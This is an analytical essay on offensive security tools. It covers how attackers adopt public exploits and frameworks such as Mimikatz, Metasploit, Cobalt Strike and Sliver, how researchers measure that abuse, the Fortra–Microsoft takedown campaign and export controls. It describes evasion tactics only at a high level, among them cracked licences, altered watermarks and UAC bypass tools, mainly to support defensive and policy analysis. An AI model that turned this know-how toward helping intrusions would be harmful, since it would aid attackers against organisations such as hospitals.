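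A personal dashboard by 7h3ram lists 4,250 exploited vulnerabilities. Attackers exploited 39.5% of them within a day, and the dashboard classes 1,004 as zero-days, meaning that attackers used them before defenders had a fix. One person compiled these figures, so they deserve less weight than the larger studies. For most zero-days, a published exploit probably didn't prompt the first attack, but it could still have helped hundreds of other attackers join in.

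### What exploit authors say about publishing

Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed 16 people who write proofs of concept, including penetration testers, independent researchers and company founders. They recruited through social media, mailing lists, conferences and personal recommendations, and chose people who had built at least one exploit from start to finish. The participants were all men and came from five continents. Most interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes. When possible, the researchers checked the participants' claims against public vulnerability records or watched them demonstrate their code.

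Several participants preferred to wait for a patch before publishing. One gave users a few months to install it, and another held back fully working attack code for a year or two. A third doubted that waiting was enough, since "a patch does not mean everyone is protected immediately". He had helped write a full exploit that attackers obtained, and several organisations suffered. He distanced himself from the work afterwards.

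Others defended publication by comparing an exploit to a knife, which is neither good nor bad until someone uses it. The comparison settles very little, because an exploit author has more control than a knife-maker over who gets the product, and also chooses when to release it and how much of the attack to automate. Many participants had firm views on all three choices, so they evidently knew this.

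Participants were also more inclined to publish when vendors were slow or unresponsive, much as in CIO's account of Delpy. One participant rarely gave vendors his real code, because he had heard of researchers who submitted an exploit privately and found it online a few days later. Another trusted only his national disclosure authority. Vendors who want researchers to keep exploits private could start by answering them promptly and keeping the submitted code safe.

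Sixteen volunteers can't tell us how common any of these views is. People who had sold exploits to criminals, or feared prosecution, had good reason not to take part, although one participant admitted to past sales and to using a Facebook flaw for his own purposes for about two months. The larger limitation is that the participants write the code, so they can explain why they publish it but are poorly placed to know whether publishing it made a hospital or a school safer.

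### Who gets the benefit

Metasploit is free, but someone has to run it, interpret the results and persuade colleagues to fix the flaws. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (Happe and Cito, 2023) describes a chronic shortage of penetration testers that leaves much software without enough testing. This shortage is one reason researchers are now building AI agents to do some of the work. Large banks and technology companies can hire testers, but for a small firm without any, a published exploit mostly means that more people can attack it.

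Such a firm benefits when the vendor fixes the product, and it benefits more if the patch installs automatically, because its staff then don't need to have heard of the exploit. Volume 7 reports that organisations closed half of their Google and Microsoft vulnerabilities in about 22 days, compared with roughly 900 days for Linux and SAP, a maker of business software. Kenna Security gives much of the credit to Google's and Microsoft's coordinated disclosure programmes and frequent automatic updates.

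Even then, the protection may not reach everyone. Windows 11 turns on Credential Guard by default only on devices that meet its licence and hardware requirements, according to Microsoft's *Credential Guard overview*. An office with old computers or a cheaper edition of Windows may therefore go without it, and is also unlikely to have a security team.

The Center for Internet Security describes an intrusion at an American local government that had to ask an outside response team for help with its antivirus and network alerts. The intruders had got in through a compromised supplier, used Mimikatz to collect administrators' passwords, and copied data from shared files. Another free testing tool would probably not have helped that government much unless someone there had time to use it.

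## Intezer's map of 129 tools: counting abuse

Researchers can count traces of attackers using public attack tools, but nobody has good figures for what defenders gain from them. Malware contains code copied from the tools, and the servers that control it respond to internet scans. In 2020, Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, used the copied code to map which attackers used which tools.

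### How Litvak traced the tools

Some offensive tools, such as Mimikatz, are complete programs. Others are libraries, pieces of code that programmers build into their own programs. Security companies seldom mention libraries in their reports on attackers, because a library is hard to recognise once it is part of a larger program. *Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) focused on libraries.

Litvak began with what *The OST map* calls "relevant leading open-source projects", choosing tools for their prominence rather than at random. He then compiled each project's source code into the machine code that a computer runs. The same source can produce different machine code depending on the settings, so he used many configurations and collected the resulting patterns. He searched for those patterns in Intezer's database of millions of malware samples. When a pattern turned up in malware that a security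 company had already tied to a particular group, he linked that group to the tool on his map.

The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that Intezer checked 80 projects in this way and added 29 script-based tools from security companies' published reports. That makes 109 tools, but ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives a total of 129. Neither outlet explains the difference.

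A match is strong evidence that a piece of malware contains the tool's code, but weaker evidence of who used the malware, since the group's name comes from the earlier report. A link also records only that a group used a tool, so a group that tried it once looks the same as one that relied on it for years.

### What attackers adopted

| Kind of tool | What it does | Most adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Memory injection | Runs code inside another program's memory | ReflectiveDllInjection, then MemoryModule |
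| Remote access | Lets an operator control a machine from a distance | Empire, PowerSploit and Quasar |
| Lateral movement | Helps an intruder move from one machine to others | Mimikatz |
| UAC bypass | Gets around the prompt that asks for permission before a program makes major changes to Windows | UACME, though Asian groups preferred Win7Elevate |
| Credential stealing | Collects passwords | None widely adopted |

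Memory injection and remote access tools were the most popular kinds of tool overall. ZDNet attributes the regional preference for Win7Elevate to the larger number of Windows 7 machines in Asia. Credential stealers were unpopular, though this category excludes Mimikatz, which also extracts passwords but which Intezer counted under lateral movement. Litvak said credential stealers failed because criminals already sold each other better ones on underground forums.

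Users ranged from criminal operations such as TrickBot to state-backed groups such as DarkHotel. According to The Daily Swig, Litvak sorted them into three tiers. Groups in the bottom tier pasted in code they barely understood and often forgot to remove text that identified it. Those in the middle tier, mostly criminals, understood the tools well enough to customise them. Those in the top tier built public code into their own toolsets or made subtle use of whole frameworks. The Russian state group Turla had used Metasploit for two years to gain initial access to networks. If an attempt failed, investigators found only traces of a program anyone could download.

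Litvak (2020), in *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware*, also counted references to open-source offensive tools in thousands of reports by security companies, going back to 2015. The number rose steadily, which he took as a sign of growing use. But it may have risen because the companies published more reports each year or became more interested in naming tools. The share of reports that mention a public tool would have been a better measure than the number of mentions.

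### Ease of use

Litvak noticed that attackers rarely used tools that required deeper understanding to use, even when they were obviously powerful. He therefore advised tool authors to make their code more complex on purpose, ZDNet reports.

Other evidence fits the observation. In its *Adversary Infrastructure Report 2020* (2021), Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about attackers, names four open-source control frameworks that both red teams and intruders adopted soon after release. All four had detailed documentation, and three had graphical interfaces that made them easier for less experienced operators to use.

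This is some evidence against the claim that attackers would build the tools anyway. If they could easily have built equivalents, they shouldn't have been put off a powerful free tool because it was hard to learn. The credential stealers support the claim, because criminals had made substitutes and preferred them. So the claim seems to be true of some kinds of tool and false of others. But Litvak's observation isn't an experiment, and attackers may have ignored the complex tools because few of them had the problems those tools solved.

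The advice also has a drawback that can't be measured with Litvak's data. A tool that is hard for criminals to use is also hard for students and for the one overworked administrator at a small company. The difficulty would affect the top tier of attackers least. And if IBM's Patrick Fussell is right about language models, complexity delays attackers less than it did in 2020.

### Turning shared code into signatures

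When several groups copy the same library, one good detection rule can catch all of them. Litvak found the same memory injection library in malware linked to Lazarus, Winnti, TrickBot, Ramsay and DarkHotel. He recognized it by text the library's author had left in the code.

A rule that searches for such text stops working once the attackers delete the text, and Litvak had seen these malware families do that. He proposed searching for the library's machine code instead. A defender picks a few small, distinctive parts of the library and compiles them with several versions of the compiler. The rule keeps the code that stays the same across versions, leaves blanks for the code that varies, and requires the parts to appear close together. The defender then tests the rule on files known to contain the library and on a large collection of other files. Litvak's first attempt also matched programs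 that didn't use the library, so he added a third part.

An attacker can evade a rule like this by rewriting the code, but then loses much of the time saved by copying it. Intezer told The Daily Swig that in June 2020 it had found many almost undetected samples of Lazarus tools by searching for code that used MemoryModule. Attackers' reliance on public code can therefore help defenders, including small organisations if their antivirus supplier adds the rules automatically. This benefit depends on attackers choosing the public library over private code, so it offsets some of the harm from publication but doesn't show that publication was worthwhile.

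Litvak suggested that authors who couldn't make their tools complex add unusual values that defenders could look for. Mimikatz, for example, can forge the tickets that Windows networks use to prove a user's identity, and by default its tickets last ten years, far longer than normal. An attacker can change a default in moments, so this mostly catches the least skilled attackers.

### Counting servers

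The other main way to count abuse is to look for attackers' servers instead of their malware. Compromised machines must be able to reach a command-and-control server, so a scanner often can too. The server's software, login page and security certificate may all reveal which framework it runs, sometimes before the operator has attacked anyone.

In its 2020 report, Recorded Future counted more than 10,000 such servers, running over 80 families of software. Roughly 1,400 of them (13.5%) ran unaltered copies of Cobalt Strike, the commercial framework. "Unaltered" meant that the operator had kept a telltale default, such as the certificate that came with the program. Recorded Future found another 393 Cobalt Strike servers that common detection methods missed, and assumed there were more. Open-source tools made up over 40% of all detections.

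The latest edition, Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), gives these shares for 2025:

| Tool | Share of servers linked to offensive security tools | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | More than half | Down from about two-thirds |
| Metasploit | More than 10% | Second in both years |
| RedGuard | About 5% | Up from about 2% |
| Supershell | More than 2% | Up from less than 0.5% |
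| Ligolo | About 2% | Up from well below 1% |

Cobalt Strike's 13.5% share and its share of more than half five years later are shares of different totals, so they don't show how much it grew. The older figure covers all the control servers Recorded Future found, including those for ordinary criminal malware, while the newer one covers only servers linked to offensive security tools. The fall since 2024 is partly due to Recorded Future tracking more of the competing tools, though it also detected slightly fewer Cobalt Strike servers. Recorded Future calls comparisons between years "imperfect".

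### Where server counts mislead

Scanning can't show whether the person running a server has permission to attack. Recorded Future thinks most of the offensive tools it tracks have both legitimate and malicious users, and in 2020 it judged that the many Cobalt Strike and Metasploit servers at large American hosting companies more likely belonged to authorised red teams. Hilt and Zahravi point out in *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States* that state-backed attackers benefit from this confusion because their activity can pass for a test.

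These counts also don't measure legitimate use. If scanners find 500 criminal servers running a tool, the case for restricting it depends partly on whether testers used it in 200 authorised tests that year or 200,000. Neither Litvak nor Recorded Future had the number of authorised tests.

The figures are also skewed toward well-known tools. Researchers have spent years learning to recognise Cobalt Strike, while a private framework with one owner may never show up in a scan. Litvak's method has a similar bias, since he could find only the code he had thought to compile.

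Counting servers is also a poor way to measure harm, because one server may control a single test machine while another controls thousands of victims. In 2020 the average server lasted 54.8 days, so an operator who needed one all year could appear in the total six or seven times. A single organisation can also shift the figures for the whole internet. *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, describes a sharp, brief rise in December 2025 that came from networks newly assigned to one organisation. Censys did not accuse that organisation of malicious intent. Counts of exposed control panels for ARTEX, one of the AI frameworks in CISA's alert, need the same caution.

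Tools rank differently in Recorded Future's data on victims than in its data on servers. Sliver, a free framework, fell out of the top five by servers in 2025, but Sliver and the variants of Cobalt Strike together accounted for about 67% of the recorded cases in which an offensive tool was used against a victim. Sliver ranked first among these tools in China and second in Brazil.

### Counting incidents instead

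Companies that respond to break-ins can avoid some of these problems, because they know an attack took place. Their figures for Cobalt Strike differ sharply from the server counts. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Cobalt Strike's implant, Beacon, appeared in more than a quarter of Mandiant's investigations in 2021 but only 2% in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) ranks Beacon fourth among malware families, after five years in first place. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), which draws on 661 cases, mostly at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, found that Cobalt Strike barely made the top 35 tools. The top tool was Impacket, a free set of Python programs for working with network protocols, whose use rose by 83% in a year.

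Cobalt Strike could account for more than half of the servers and still appear in only 2% of the investigations. The server figure compares it only with other offensive tools and includes testers' servers, while the investigation figure compares it with everything Mandiant found in real intrusions. The investigation figures are better evidence about attackers, and they are consistent with a fall in unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike. But they are weak evidence about public tools as a whole, because Impacket is also a public tool.

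Incident data are biased too. Red Canary's *2026 Threat Detection Report* (2026) leaves out confirmed tests and ranks threats by how many customers they affected, which addresses two weaknesses of server counts. But Red Canary tries to stop intruders early, so it sees many of their first steps and fewer of the tools they use later. It notes that companies called in after a breach have the opposite bias.

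The choice of what to count can determine which tool ranks first. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) looked at 215 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026 and could link only 43, or 20%, to known tools used after the break-in. Offensive security tools came second with 26 appearances, behind data-stealing malware with 29. However, two campaigns drove the figures for the leading tools. One used Cobalt Strike with 13 different vulnerabilities, which added 13 to Cobalt Strike's count.

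### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers carry out 1,000 attacks a year, each costing its victim £10,000. In the second year, some of them switch from private tools to a free public one but change nothing else. Investigators know the public tool well, so they notice 80% of the attacks that use it, compared with 40% of other attacks.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
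| Attacks with the public tool | 100 | 400 |
| Attacks with private tools | 900 | 600 |
| Total harm | £10 million | £10 million |
| Observed attacks with the public tool | 80 | 320 |
| Observed attacks with private tools | 360 | 240 |
| All observed attacks | 440 | 560 |
| Public tool's share of observed attacks | 18% | 57% |

The public tool's share triples and observed attacks rise by 27%, but victims lose exactly as much as before. A newspaper could accurately report both increases and still mislead readers about the harm.

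The opposite error is also possible. If attacks of both kinds had doubled, the tool's share would have stayed at 18% while the harm rose to £20 million. This could happen if a free tool drew new people into crime and some of them later moved on to private tools.

### What the counts settle

The counts show that abuse of public tools is common. Litvak's code matches, the scans and the incident reports have different weaknesses, but all show criminals and states using these tools routinely. Hilt and Zahravi list 15 open-source tools used by state-backed groups and say the list is incomplete. Anyone who defends publication has to argue that the benefits outweigh this abuse, or that much of the harm would have happened anyway.

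The counts also give some support to the claim about attribution. A library shared by five malware families is less useful for telling them apart, and Turla evidently valued the cover that Metasploit gave it.

These counts don't show that releasing the tools increased total harm, because each one starts with attacks or servers that already exist. Recorded Future argued in 2021 that state-sponsored spies will use whatever works and have little reason to develop anything new while their targets can't stop public tools. A scan would record the spies' servers in the same way as those of a gang that couldn't have written its own tools.

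Litvak remained ambivalent. He told The Daily Swig that there was still no hard data on the benefits, but he doubted that control frameworks and remote access tools did much good, because they give intruders everything they need for the next break-in.

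## Cobalt Strike and its substitutes: vetted sales, pirated copies and takedowns

Anyone could download the open-source tools on Litvak's map. But Cobalt Strike, the framework that leads Recorded Future's server counts, is a commercial product whose supplier vets customers before selling it. Criminals and states got hold of it anyway, and since 2023 its owner has been trying to take it away from them. The campaign provides evidence on whether vetting customers can keep an attack tool from attackers, and on what attackers do when someone shuts down their copies.

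### How the licence worked, and how attackers got round it

Cobalt Strike dates from 2012, and the security company Fortra bought it in 2020, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Testers use it after they have broken into a system. Its implant, Beacon, can copy files, record keystrokes and collect passwords.

Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) explains that Fortra vets buyers and requires them to follow usage restrictions and export controls. Licensed copies write a customer number, called a watermark, into the implants they build. If investigators find an implant on a victim's machine, the number may lead Fortra to the customer whose copy built it. Microsoft adds that Fortra helps customers check whether their licences have been compromised.

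These checks only affect people who ask Fortra for a copy. Criminals stole older versions, removed the licence check and could also alter the watermark. ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow* describes how the cracked copies spread through file-sharing sites, social media and dark web markets. SiliconANGLE (2022) reports that somebody allegedly leaked the source code in 2020, and Recorded Future gives the long availability of leaked code as one reason the tool is still so common. A source leak is worse for the supplier than a cracked program, because anyone with the source can change the parts that security software recognises and build a new version.

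The licence did hinder attackers somewhat, because their cracked copies slowly went out of date. Greg Sinclair, a Google security engineer quoted by Bitdefender, said these copies were just as powerful as the retail product but couldn't easily be upgraded.

The attackers who hit Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive, in 2021 used an old copy of Cobalt Strike. According to Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives*, they tricked an employee with a phishing email and a malicious spreadsheet, then used that person's computer to enter the network. With help from the cracked copy, they spent weeks moving from hospital to hospital, opening private files and infecting thousands of other machines. By the time they demanded a ransom, they had hijacked more than 80% of the IT system, and an organisation of over 100,000 people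 had to go offline.

It's hard to say how much of this harm to blame on the cracked copy, because the attackers got in through a spreadsheet and a capable gang might have moved around the network with Metasploit or Empire instead. More broadly, Microsoft links more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations, in more than 19 countries, to ransomware families that attackers have deployed with cracked copies, but some of those attacks may not have involved Cobalt Strike.

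### Detection rules, a court order and a police operation

Google acted first, in November 2022. Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers* reports that the company published 165 rules for recognising Cobalt Strike's components. The rules were written in YARA, the pattern-matching format that Litvak had used for shared libraries. Google had found 34 cracked versions, and Sinclair told The Hacker News (2022) that the aim was to "excise the bad versions while leaving the legitimate ones untouched".

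The licence made this possible by making it hard for pirates to upgrade. A rule aimed at particular old releases would catch many pirates and spare customers who kept their software current. Nobody could write such a rule for Empire, because criminals and testers download the same release on the same day. The Cobalt Strike rules might still flag a customer who hadn't updated, and an attacker with the source code could rebuild the tool to avoid them.

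Fortra and Microsoft then sued in a federal court in New York, together with the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Health-ISAC), through which healthcare organisations exchange warnings about attacks. On 31 March 2023 the court issued an order allowing them to disrupt the servers and domains behind cracked copies. Investigators identify a server running a cracked copy and notify the internet provider or the national response team responsible. If the provider takes the server offline, the criminals lose contact with their victims' machines. The partners can also seize a domain and "sinkhole" it, which means redirecting its traffic to a computer the attackers don't control.

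Part of the case rested on copyright, because the attackers had altered and copied code that belonged to Fortra and Microsoft. The companies could object to that without knowing who the attackers were, which mattered because Microsoft admitted that it didn't know their exact identities. It had seen malicious servers in China, the United States and Russia, and had seen groups acting in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use cracked copies. Microsoft expected the criminals to try to recover, and said the partners would have to continue their efforts.

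Police forces joined the effort through Operation Morpheus, led by Britain's National Crime Agency. After a three-year investigation, the participants flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries in July 2024, and the providers took down 593 of them. Fortra (2025) describes the operation and its own continuing work, which includes sending takedown notices automatically, repeating them until a pirated copy disappears, and watching the cooperative sites in case it returns. The company has also changed the software to block the methods that pirates used on older versions.

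Fortra's report, published in March 2025 as the campaign approached its second anniversary, gave these results:

- The number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years.
- The partners had seized and sinkholed more than 200 malicious domains.
- The average time from detecting a server to taking it down was less than one week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

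### What the 80% counts

Fortra did the counting, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its product is under control. The report gives no starting or final number and no method. ITPro adds that the figure refers to copies observed daily. The Record's headline describes a fall in malicious use, and TechTarget's *Cobalt Strike abuse drops 80% following takedown campaign* describes a fall in abuse, but a fall in the number of copies is not the same as either.

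Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks malicious servers and domains, found a much smaller change. Its *Botnet Threat Update* (2024) recorded a 41% fall in Cobalt Strike misuse in the first half of 2024, before Operation Morpheus. The next update recorded a 12% rise in the number of servers in the half-year that included the operation. The number rose another 10%, to 4,107, in the first half of 2025, when Fortra announced its success. These percentages imply a count of about 5,700 in late 2023 and a decline of about 28% from then until early 2025, well short of 80%. That comparison starts a few months after the court order, so it could miss an early drop.

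Both organisations could be right, because a daily count depends on how long servers survive. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers set up 100 servers every week. If each server lasts ten weeks, about 1,000 are online on any given day. If providers instead remove each one after two weeks, only about 200 are online, an 80% fall, even though attackers are setting up as many as before. Spamhaus adds up the servers it identifies over six months, so faster removal wouldn't lower its total, and might raise it if attackers replaced the servers they lost.

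Faster removal would still be an achievement, because an attacker who loses a server in the middle of an intrusion may also lose access to the victim. But it would mean that the campaign had made Cobalt Strike harder to operate without making it much harder to obtain, whereas Fortra describes the fall as drastically reducing the tool's availability. Fortra's average removal time is also hard to interpret unless it includes servers that providers never removed. In Operation Morpheus, 97 of the 690 addresses were still up when Fortra reported.

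Fortra's count may also have fallen partly because some copies became harder to detect. In 2020, Recorded Future found hundreds of Cobalt Strike servers that common detection methods missed, and removing the recognisable ones gives attackers a reason to disguise the rest.

Evidence from real intrusions makes a large decline more believable but doesn't clearly credit the campaign for it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives Beacon's share of the company's investigations for each year:

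| Year | Share of investigations with Beacon | What happened that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% | |
| 2021 | 28% | Attack on Ireland's health service |
| 2022 | 15% | Google's rules, in November |
| 2023 | 10% | Court order, in March |
| 2024 | 5% | Operation Morpheus, in July |
| 2025 | 2% | |

By the end of 2022, the share had fallen by nearly half from its 2021 level, before the court order and too early for Google's rules to explain much of the drop. If it had halved every year after 2021, it would have reached 14%, 7%, 3.5% and then just under 2%, close to what Mandiant found. The takedowns did not visibly steepen the fall. They may have kept it going when it would otherwise have levelled off, and six numbers are too few to rule that out. But security software was getting better at detecting Beacon throughout this period, which alone would have given attackers a reason to try something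 else. The mix of cases also changes from year to year. Mandiant's recent caseload includes, for example, North Korean IT workers with false identities, who have less need for a tool like this.

### The drop in 2026

Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) counted 1,110 Cobalt Strike servers in the first half of 2026, down 68% from 3,451 in the previous six months. This was the largest percentage decline since Spamhaus began tracking the tool, and it came more than a year after Fortra's announcement. Spamhaus couldn't tell whether disruption, a change of tactics or both caused it.

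Changes at Chinese hosting companies may be part of the explanation. The number of malicious servers of all kinds in China fell by 58% in the same period, including falls of 61% at Alibaba and 66% at Tencent. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), from a British security company, found 42% of Cobalt Strike's servers in China in 2025, many of them at those two companies. If the same share of the Cobalt Strike servers counted by Spamhaus were in China, and they disappeared at the same rate as malicious servers there overall, they would account for a little over a third of the drop in Spamhaus' Cobalt Strike count. It could also be that Cobalt Strike's users left and the Chinese totals fell as a result.

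Other trackers had not yet reported such a large drop. Recorded Future saw only a slight decline in Cobalt Strike detections during 2025. Bridewell counted 3,944 servers that year, at least a third fewer than in 2024, but it gives a figure above 6,000 elsewhere in the same report, so its totals may be unreliable.

### Where attackers could go instead

Fortra expected attackers to adapt. Bob Erdman, its associate vice president of research and development, told ITPro that they might move their servers to countries where Fortra and the police had less reach, or take up other control frameworks. Help Net Security mentioned attackers who had already switched to the frameworks Brute Ratel and DeimosC2 in November 2022, four months before the court order.

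Brute Ratel is the closest commercial equivalent to Cobalt Strike. Its developer, Chetan Nayak, also checks companies before selling them a licence. In July 2022 researchers at Palo Alto Networks described a sample that resembled the work of a Russian state group, and that September a cracked copy began circulating among criminals. This order suggests that attackers had found a way to obtain the tool before anyone removed its licence check. A supplier can block a crack in the next version, but that doesn't stop buyers from lying or customers from losing control of legitimate copies.

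Yet Brute Ratel never became dominant. It accounted for 4% of the tool servers Bridewell tracked in 2024 and 3.1% in 2025, and it dropped out of Spamhaus' top 20 in early 2025. Its known users in 2025 included experienced attackers such as the ransomware gang Black Basta and the Russian state group Midnight Blizzard.

Nighthawk, from the British company MDSec, has fewer customers. Researchers at Proofpoint found it in September 2022 in what looked like an authorised test, and they knew of no attackers who had adopted it. It is not in Spamhaus' lists of the 20 most common malware families for 2025 and the first half of 2026. Tighter control of sales may be part of the reason, but having fewer customers also means that fewer criminals have heard of the tool, there are fewer copies to steal, and defenders get less practice at detecting it.

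Sliver, Havoc and AdaptixC2 are open-source, so their developers can't control who uses them. British and American agencies reported in May 2021 that Russia's foreign intelligence service had used Sliver, which the security firm Bishop Fox publishes. Attackers used Havoc against a government organisation in early 2023, within months of its release. Palo Alto Networks found AdaptixC2 in real attacks in May 2025, and by the end of that year Mandiant had seen the AdaptixC2 implant in 5% of its ransomware investigations, the same share as the well-known Qilin ransomware.

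| Tool | Who can get a copy | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Brute Ratel | Vetted buyers, and anyone with a cracked copy | 4% of Bridewell's tool servers in 2024, 3.1% in 2025 |
| Nighthawk | A smaller group of vetted buyers | Absent from Spamhaus' top 20 |
| Sliver | Anyone | 495 servers in late 2024, 3,008 in early 2026 (Spamhaus) |
| Havoc | Anyone | 192 servers in late 2024, 357 in early 2026 (Spamhaus) |
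| AdaptixC2 | Anyone | More servers than Havoc or Brute Ratel in each of the last three months of 2025 (Bridewell) |

AdaptixC2's rise is harder to measure than the others' because Bridewell only began looking for it during 2025, so its yearly total of 153 servers is probably too low. The monthly figures are more informative. In December, Bridewell found 93 AdaptixC2 servers, 65 for Havoc and 63 for Brute Ratel.

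### Did they switch?

The totals for Cobalt Strike and the two best-measured free tools come from the 2026 report, Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2025) and the edition for late 2025.

| Period | Cobalt Strike | Sliver | Havoc | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 192 | 4,424 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 458 | 5,742 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 515 | 5,870 |
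| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 357 | 4,475 |

Between the first and last rows, the number of Cobalt Strike servers fell by 2,627, while the combined number of Sliver and Havoc servers rose by 2,678. It looks as if every attacker who gave up Cobalt Strike switched to a free tool.

The pattern is less clear in the rows in between. Sliver and Havoc both more than doubled in early 2025, when Cobalt Strike was growing too, so Fortra's takedowns can't account for all of their new users. When Cobalt Strike collapsed in early 2026, the free tools together gained only about 950 servers, some 40% of what Cobalt Strike lost. Some operators of the servers that weren't replaced this way may have moved to ordinary remote-access malware or to frameworks that Spamhaus can't recognise, and others may have stopped.

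Server locations are another reason to doubt that Cobalt Strike's users moved to Sliver in large numbers. In Bridewell's data for 2025, more than three-quarters of Cobalt Strike's servers were in China, the United States and Hong Kong, and Chinese providers hosted a large share. Only 5% of Sliver's servers were in China, with larger groups in the United States, the Netherlands and Germany. Attackers can rent servers anywhere, but if many had switched, one might expect them to have kept some of their hosting habits.

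Trackers disagree on how fast Sliver grew. Bridewell says Sliver's share of tool servers rose from about 15% to 23%, but the total Bridewell tracked fell from more than 15,000 to 10,272, so the number of Sliver servers barely rose, from roughly 2,250 to 2,381. In Recorded Future's ranking, Sliver dropped out of the top five. Some of the servers may also belong to authorised testers, since red teams have reason to leave Cobalt Strike now that every antivirus product looks for it.

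Tracking individual groups would show more about the effect of takedowns than counting servers does. Bridewell links Black Basta to both Brute Ratel and AdaptixC2 in the same year, which suggests that an experienced gang may keep several frameworks and use whichever one works against a given victim. Losing Cobalt Strike would be an inconvenience for such a gang. No study has yet followed a few dozen groups through the takedowns and recorded which changed tools, how long it took and how many attacks they carried out in the meantime.

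Takedowns of ordinary criminal malware have produced a similar pattern, which Bridewell calls "rotation rather than eradication". Police took down the servers of Latrodectus, a program that installs other malware, in May 2025. It fell out of Spamhaus' top 20, came back later that year with 370 servers, and had dropped out again by mid-2026. LummaC2 remained the most common data-stealing program in Recorded Future's 2025 server counts despite a large operation against it in May 2025. Its operators moved to hosting companies more tolerant of crime, and a rival, Vidar, took some of its business.

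### How much of an 80% fall survives

Nobody knows how many attackers switch tools, which is all one would need to calculate the effect of switching easily, so the figures below are invented. In this example, attackers carry out 1,000 attacks a year with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, and a campaign cuts this to 200. Some share of the other 800 attacks go ahead with a different tool. In the last column, the substitute is worse, so one in five attacks that would have succeeded with Cobalt Strike fails.

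| Share of the 800 that switch | Attacks with other tools | Total attacks | Fall in attacks | Fall if the substitute is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 200 | 400 | 60% | 64% |
| 50% | 400 | 600 | 40% | 48% |
| 75% | 600 | 800 | 20% | 32% |
| All | 800 | 1,000 | 0% | 16% |

In general, the fall in successful attacks equals 80% × (1 − *s* × *e*), where *s* is the share of attackers who switch to a substitute and *e* is its effectiveness relative to the original. If half switch to an equally effective tool, successful attacks fall by 40% instead of 80%. If all of them switch to a tool that is a fifth less effective, successful attacks still fall by 16%.

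The quality of the free alternatives therefore matters a great deal to anyone thinking of restricting a tool. In 2012, a criminal who lost access to Cobalt Strike would have had few good substitutes. By 2025 there were several, with active developers and growing numbers of users. If Fortra and Microsoft had run the same campaign ten years earlier, it might have prevented more attacks, even if the headline figure had been the same 80%.

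The table leaves out the mistakes a gang makes and the time it loses when it has to learn a new framework. This could matter a lot to the hospitals it would have attacked that month. But the benefit is temporary, because attackers who have learned Sliver don't need to learn it again.

### What vetting and takedowns each need

Vetting delayed attackers' access to Cobalt Strike and made their copies easier to recognise. Attackers had to wait for somebody to steal and crack a version, and then had trouble updating it, so Google could compile a list of old releases to look for. The licence also legally distinguished Fortra's customers from everyone else. But vetting did not keep the tool scarce, because once a good crack was circulating, rejecting every dishonest applicant would have had little effect on pirates' access.

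Takedowns make an attack harder to sustain, because an attacker who loses a server has to rent another, set it up and regain access to any victims who haven't yet removed the intruder. Servers are cheap, so the main loss is the access. Speed matters for this reason. Removing a server within a few days may interrupt a ransomware attack like the one in Ireland, where the intruders spent weeks inside the network, but attackers have little further use for a server once it has delivered the ransomware.

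This requires someone with legal standing to act, and Fortra's came largely from the licence. It could treat any cracked copy as a violation, regardless of who was running it or what they were doing. Sliver's developers have given everyone permission to copy it, so no copy is unauthorised. Police can still seize a Sliver server that criminals are using, as they did with LummaC2 and Latrodectus servers, but they need evidence of the crime beyond the presence of the software.

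The tool must also be recognisable. Cobalt Strike was unusually easy to recognise because it had been studied for more than a decade and a fixed set of old releases was in circulation. Bridewell had no rule for AdaptixC2 until 2025, and a group can make an open-source framework even harder to recognise by editing it before each attack.

Finally, investigators have to find the servers and get the companies that own the hardware to switch them off. Scanners can find many of these servers, but attackers can hide one behind a large content network such as Cloudflare. Removal takes longer outside the United States, according to Fortra's own averages. Some hosts, known as "bulletproof", attract criminals by ignoring complaints. One of them, Stark Industries, is a newcomer in second place on Spamhaus' 2026 list of the networks with the most new malicious servers.

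## Export rules and GitHub's exploit policy: limits set from outside

Fortra could act against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike because it owned the program. Governments have used export rules to try to limit the spread of attack tools they neither wrote nor sold, and GitHub has used its terms for hosting code to try to do the same.

### What the Wassenaar Arrangement controlled

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including the United States, Russia and nearly all of the EU, that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military applications) to control. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) explains that an export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending an item abroad, but doesn't ban the export. The arrangement has no legal force, so each member must put the controls into its own law.

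During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software against dissidents. In 2013 Britain and France negotiated the addition of "intrusion software" to the list. To meet the definition, software must be designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective measures. It must also either extract data from a device or change how a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside.

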